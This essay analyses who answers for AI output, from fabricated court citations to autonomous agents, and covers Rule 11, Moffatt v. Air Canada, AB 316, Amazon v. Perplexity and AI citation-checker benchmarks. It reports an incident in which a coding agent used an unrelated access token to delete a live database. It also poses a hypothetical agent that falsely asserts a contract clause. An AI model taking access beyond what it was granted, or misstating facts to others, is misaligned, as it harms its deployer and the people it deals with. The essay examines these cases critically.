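He also wants the committee that drafts the rule to say what a reasonable inquiry into AI output requires. Lawyers would at least have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and review any AI-written argument for logic and merit.

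To explain the second change, Rodriguez imagines a lawyer named Hal who withdraws his fake cases within the 21 days, pays nothing and cites fake cases again in his next brief. His opponent, Hillary, could avoid the wait by using her own brief to tell the judge about the fakes, but she would then lose the chance to recover her costs under the rule.

Ending the safe harbour would help Hillary, but it would also give Hal less reason to withdraw the citations quickly. Letting judges give credit for a correction would only partly replace a guarantee of no penalty. The proposed wording is also narrower than Rodriguez intends. He says in his note that it covers false quotations and other misstatements of law, but the text mentions only "non-existent legal authorities", and false quotations are usually attributed to real cases. He keeps the exclusion for discovery, so the amended rule still wouldn't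 have applied to the motions in *Johnson*.

Of the three changes, the one on fees seems the most promising. Rodriguez presents it mainly as a way to make penalties more severe, but it could also make detection more likely. Opposing parties are often best placed to find a fake case, but they may have to pay for the search themselves. A better chance of recovering that money would encourage them to look for fake cases and report them to the judge.

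The change would also compensate opponents, even if it deterred nobody. In a 2005 Federal Judicial Center survey, which Rodriguez cites, 55% of federal trial judges thought Rule 11 should both deter and compensate.

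## Whether the lessons carry over to AI agents

Rule 11 assumes that a person signs whatever reaches the court. An AI agent can act without anyone approving each step, and people already use agents to shop, send email and change software. Judges found it fairly easy to decide who should answer for a fabricated citation because litigation gave them six things:

- a named signer
- a moment of signing, when that person could still stop the document
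- a claim that anyone could check
- an opponent with a motive to check it
- a public record of the errors and penalties
- a judge with power over the signer

### A café owner's agent

Suppose a café owner connects an agent to her email and her business credit card. One evening she tells it to move her coffee order to a cheaper supplier. Overnight it orders 600 kilos from a new roaster, although she normally buys 60. It also emails the old supplier to say that clause 14 of their contract lets her leave without notice, although the contract has only 12 clauses. She finds out about the order and the email the next morning.

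Both suppliers know whom to contact, because the order was charged to her card and the email came from her address. But those details only identify whose accounts the agent used. One company may have built the agent and another the model inside it, and both had more influence over the email's wording than she did.

With an AI agent, there is usually no point at which a person signs the finished work. LoDuca had the *Mata* brief in front of him and could have looked up the cases before he filed it. The café owner made her last decision in the evening, before either message existed, so she could have examined only her own instruction and the access she was giving the agent.

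The claim about clause 14 is much like an invented case, because anyone with a copy of the contract can check it. The coffee order contains nothing false, and it is a mistake only because she wanted less coffee. If she had told the agent to buy "enough for the summer", even she might not be sure whether it had made a mistake. Much of what agents do involves similar choices, which may be unwise but which nobody can check by looking them up.

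The old supplier will check the contract because it stands to lose a customer, but the new roaster has just made a very large sale and has no reason to ask questions. Sometimes there is no other party to check what an agent does. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. PocketOS had no opponent who might have checked that step first.

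The café owner's dispute will probably end in a refund or an angry phone call, and neither leaves a public record. Researchers who study AI failures outside the courts mostly have to rely on the press. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one media article for each. The researchers could classify the reported response in 6,893 of them. The articles record what companies and others reportedly did or promised, but the data don't show whether they kept their promises or whether the responses helped. Court rulings are an incomplete record too, but a sanctions order at least shows that a judge imposed a penalty and why.

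A federal judge can act on a fake citation without waiting for a complaint, but nobody supervises business email that way. No judge has power over the café owner until somebody sues her, so the old supplier would have to decide whether the lost notice period was worth a lawsuit.

The result changes if the agent files a lawsuit for her. Rule 11 requires a party without a lawyer to sign personally, the other side has a reason to look up the cases she cites, and a judge can sanction her. But software with her login could put her name on a document she had never opened. Something similar happened in *Wadsworth*, where the motions carried the electronic signatures of two lawyers who apparently never received them, and the judge fined both.

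So the conditions hold for an agent's court filings and partly hold for its false statements to people who will be worse off because of them. They mostly fail for its purchases and for accidents inside a company.

### The law on agents so far

In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* called its title question "wide open" where consumers are the victims. Contract law is more settled because legislators dealt with automated trading in the 1990s. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts and signatures. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the agents did.

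So the café owner has probably bought 600 kilos of coffee. The ordinary law of mistake might still help her if the roaster had reason to know the order was an error.

The model law treats an electronic agent as a tool, because its drafters reasoned that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. They had in mind programs that followed preset instructions, such as a bookseller's ordering system. They also foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition if it arrived. So the rule covers the café owner's agent, but the drafters justified it with much more predictable software in mind.

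The usual starting point for statements is a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. A page on the same website ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount, which the airline refused. Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

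Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", which he called "remarkable" and rejected. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, saying that customers have no reason to think one page is more reliable than another.

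Courts in fabricated-citation cases put the duty to check on the person who used the chatbot, while *Moffatt* put it on the company that offered one to the public. These approaches are consistent because the responsible party in each case is the one that presented the output to somebody else. A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves".

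*Moffatt* is weak authority for any broader rule. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a company can disclaim what its chatbot tells customers. The airline also did not explain what kind of chatbot it was. The chatbot only gave information and did not book the flights.

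California legislators cited *Moffatt* when they passed AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). The law applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) gives the text of the law, which bars such a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

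This defence was rare to begin with. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used it successfully, and cited *Moffatt* as an attempt. *Moffatt* is a weaker example than it appears, because the analysis quotes a news report in which the airline itself calls the chatbot a separate legal entity. In the decision, those words are Rivers's summary of an argument the airline had barely explained.

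Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text largely resolves this concern, because defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. AB 316 therefore does not decide who pays. If the old supplier sued the café owner in California, neither she nor the vendor could argue in defense that the agent had acted on its own, but she could argue that the vendor shared the blame, and the vendor could cite her instructions.

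### Amazon v. Perplexity

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide how a computer-crime law applies to a shopping agent. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon tried to block the Assistant, sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, and then sued. In March, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on.

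Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, which required it to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorization. Whether Perplexity had done so depended on how the Assistant works. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers.

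The judges concluded that the user, with the Assistant's help, is the one who accesses Amazon. They treated the Assistant as a tool because the statute concerns access by a person. They lifted the order against Perplexity and sent the case back to the trial court. The Ninth Circuit left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

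The judges had sounded less sure at the hearing in June. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court avoided that question by finding a person who had intent, the user.

This resembles the signer rule, since the person who starts the tool counts as the one who acted. But the judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" and said they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. They decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. One of their reasons also applies only to statutes with criminal penalties, which courts interpret narrowly when the wording is unclear. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally,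 its customers might have committed a crime by helping.

The ruling also makes responsibility depend on how an agent is built. WSGR, a law firm that advises technology companies, concludes that companies offering agents should avoid connecting their own computers directly to other people's websites. A court might rule differently on an agent that ran on the vendor's servers and logged in from there, even if it bought the same item for the same customer. That distinction makes sense in a law against breaking into computers, but it would be a poor way to decide who pays when an agent orders 600 kilos of coffee.

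Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. Those terms are a contract between Amazon and the customer, so a customer whose agent breaks them could face a claim or lose an account, even though Perplexity's servers determined the agent's actions.

### The case for making the deployer answer

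The simplest way to extend the signer rule to AI agents is to hold the deployer responsible for what the agent does. The deployer is the person or business that sets the agent a task and gives it access to accounts, money or data. Deployers choose the agent, control its access, and benefit when it works. Outsiders can usually identify them because the agent acts through their accounts.

A deployer rule would also spare victims a difficult investigation. Judges could sanction the lawyers without finding out why ChatGPT invented *Varghese*. Similarly, the old supplier could hold the café owner to the contract without knowing which company made the model, or whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it. The owner would have to take up any dispute with the vendor herself.

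The law already treats employers this way. An employer generally has to compensate people whom an employee wrongly injures in the course of work, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee carefully. The Federal Trade Commission seems to be moving toward the same approach for AI. Brinsa reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

A deployer's duty would be harder to define. A signer makes a reasonable inquiry after the document is written, but a deployer has to take care before the agent acts, by limiting what it can do. The café owner could have set a spending limit of $1,000 or asked to see every email before it went out. At PocketOS, the useful precaution would have been to keep a token that could delete the live database out of the agent's reach. Setting such limits is closer to a law firm's duty to supervise than to a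 signer's duty to read, and judges have been fairly lenient about supervision when firms had a written policy.

There is also a choice between negligence and strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the deployer pays only for a failure to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether that is enough if agents can harm outsiders even when everyone has used them carefully. In that case, nobody is negligent and the victim bears the loss. AB 316 would not change this, because a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Under strict liability, the deployer would pay however careful it was, as the employer does. Florida's new signature rule, read literally, comes close to this for citations.

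Strict liability suits a bank or an airline, which can test an agent, insure against its mistakes and spread the cost over many customers. It is much harsher on a café owner who pays a monthly subscription and can't see how the agent works.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

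One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Elish argued that in both cases too much of the blame went to the people at the controls.

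An agent can put its user in much the same position. Suppose the café owner had asked to approve every step, and the agent showed her 40 requests that evening, each with a one-line summary. The summary of the email might read "Notify current supplier of cancellation". She would approve it, and the log would record that she had approved a false statement about her contract. Like the light at Three Mile Island, the summary describes the intended action and leaves out what she needed to know.

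Most lawyers in the citation cases can't claim to be in a crumple zone, because they had control over the filing and didn't use it. They had the full text or could have asked for it, and looking up a case takes minutes. Even Taly Goody in *Wadsworth* could have refused to let her signature go on motions she had not seen. Elish's objection fits better for people without a lawyer or a legal database who rely on a chatbot, and judges have mostly given them warnings.

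Some deployers have considerable control over their AI systems. Air Canada chose its chatbot, put it on its website and could correct it. Making the airline pay moved the loss from a passenger with no control to a company with much more, the opposite of what Elish describes. Her objection is strongest against a rule that treats the airline and the café owner alike.

Liability itself may give large customers more control over their agents, because customers who have to pay for an agent's mistakes will demand spending limits and clear summaries, and vendors will compete to offer them. This is less likely with consumers, who often don't know about a risk until it has harmed them. Michael Cohen did not know that Bard could invent cases, so he had no reason to look for a chatbot that didn't.

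A better rule would decide separately who must answer to the injured outsider and who finally bears the loss, which the signer rule treats as one question. The old supplier never chose the agent and should be able to hold the café owner to their contract. She should then be able to recover from the vendor if neither her instructions nor the access she gave the agent could explain what it did, such as inventing clause 14. At present she probably can't recover much, because consumer terms like OpenAI's cap such claims. Until that changes, a deployer rule would leave small users with losses they could have done little to prevent.

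### Whether software can do the checking

A person can't check every step of an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour. The user could have a second system check the agent's work. A person who signs a court filing can use software to help but remains responsible for the result, and New South Wales does not let lawyers leave it to another AI tool to verify citations. How much to rely on automated checking depends partly on how well it works, which researchers have measured more carefully for citations than for purchases or emails.

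Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite, with 1,300 excerpts containing 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and planted errors in half of them. They replaced a reference with an impossible one, changed a word or two in a quotation, or altered what the brief said a court had decided. The other 300 excerpts are summaries of court decisions written by language models, and only 42 of these summaries were correct.

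The checkers were themselves agents. Each kept a running list of the citations in an excerpt and marked every item as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then searched a legal database or the web, updated the list and chose its next action, up to a limit of 30 steps. The GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% when GPT-5 answered without searching. The agent took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt.

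Finding errors is called recall, and it is only half of the job. A checker that flagged every citation would find all the errors and be useless. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and for the GPT-5 agent it was 40.8%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55

An F1 score of 55.0% therefore hides a lopsided result, with few missed errors and about three false alarms for every two real ones.

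In ordinary use the false alarms would be a bigger problem. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are wrong, far more than in most briefs. If *b* is the share of citations that are wrong, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of sound citations that the checker flags, then

share of warnings that are right = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Liu and colleagues do not report *f*, but the other figures allow a rough estimate if each warning concerns one citation and the test excerpts resemble the whole benchmark. The table also gives a result for Claude Code, a commercial coding agent they ran with Claude Opus 4.8.

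| Checker | Errors found | Warnings that are right, in the benchmark | Sound citations flagged (estimate) | Warnings that would be right if 1 citation in 20 were wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 40% | 10% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 6% | 34% |

A lawyer using the GPT-5 agent on such a brief would have to check ten warnings to find one real error. That is tolerable for a lawyer who has to read every case anyway, since the warnings only suggest where to start. But someone who hoped to skip the reading would have good reason to start ignoring warnings that are false nine times out of ten. Even the Claude agent's warnings would be wrong about two times in three.

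Even an imperfect checker could prevent many bad filings. At the fabrication rate the same researchers measured for GPT-5.1, a draft with 20 citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one fake. If the checker caught 84.4% of fakes and somebody removed them, the chance would fall to about 19%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the checker does not tend to miss the same fakes that the drafting model would miss.

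The checking agents also failed in ways that would concern anyone hoping to run them unsupervised. The researchers examined the GPT-5 agent's misses for three kinds of error and found that 36.7% happened because it ran out of steps, sometimes after repeating a search that had already failed. Another 30.6% were reliability failures, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. The agent found only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

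Real documents are much longer than the excerpts, half of which contained no more than two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. At the GPT-5 agent's pace, checking that brief would take over 4,000 steps, with many more chances for the agent to stop early, so someone would then have to check whether it had finished.

### Knowing when to stop

A careful assistant who can't find a case that supports the argument tells the lawyer. In Demir's multiple-choice test, text-generating models often picked a holding even when the correct one was missing. One passage concerned a court's refusal to create a new remedy with hindsight. Demir had replaced the correct holding with one about the timing of claims, and all six models chose the replacement.

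Demir also gave the test to four decision models, the kind he used as a second check. When the correct holding was missing, the most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong one 30% of the time, compared with 38% for the best text-generating model. Jev did better partly because it answered "none of these" more often in general. It gave that answer in 26% of the questions where the correct holding was present, while every text-generating model did so in fewer than 8%.

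Combining the two kinds of model gives a user more choice. With a decision model as a second check, wrong answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily, when the correct holding was available, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a needless check. If a wrong answer costs *k* times as much, the second model is worth using when

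9.4*k* + 12.7 < 18.4*k* + 3.0

or when *k* is above about 1.1. A wrong citation in a court filing surely costs more than that. Demir knows of no measured value for *k* in legal research, so he tried several. With *k* at 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong answers fell to about 2% or less.

For an agent, *k* varies from step to step. It is small for a search, moderate for an order that the café owner can cancel, and enormous for deleting a live database. A sensible agent would therefore act freely on steps that someone can easily undo and ask before the others. Demir's results suggest that it would have to ask often if mistakes were serious, and that it would sometimes go ahead when it should have asked. Those results come from choosing between legal holdings, so the rates will differ for purchases and emails. The person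 who answers the agent's requests also needs enough information and time to refuse, or their approval will only make it easier to blame them.
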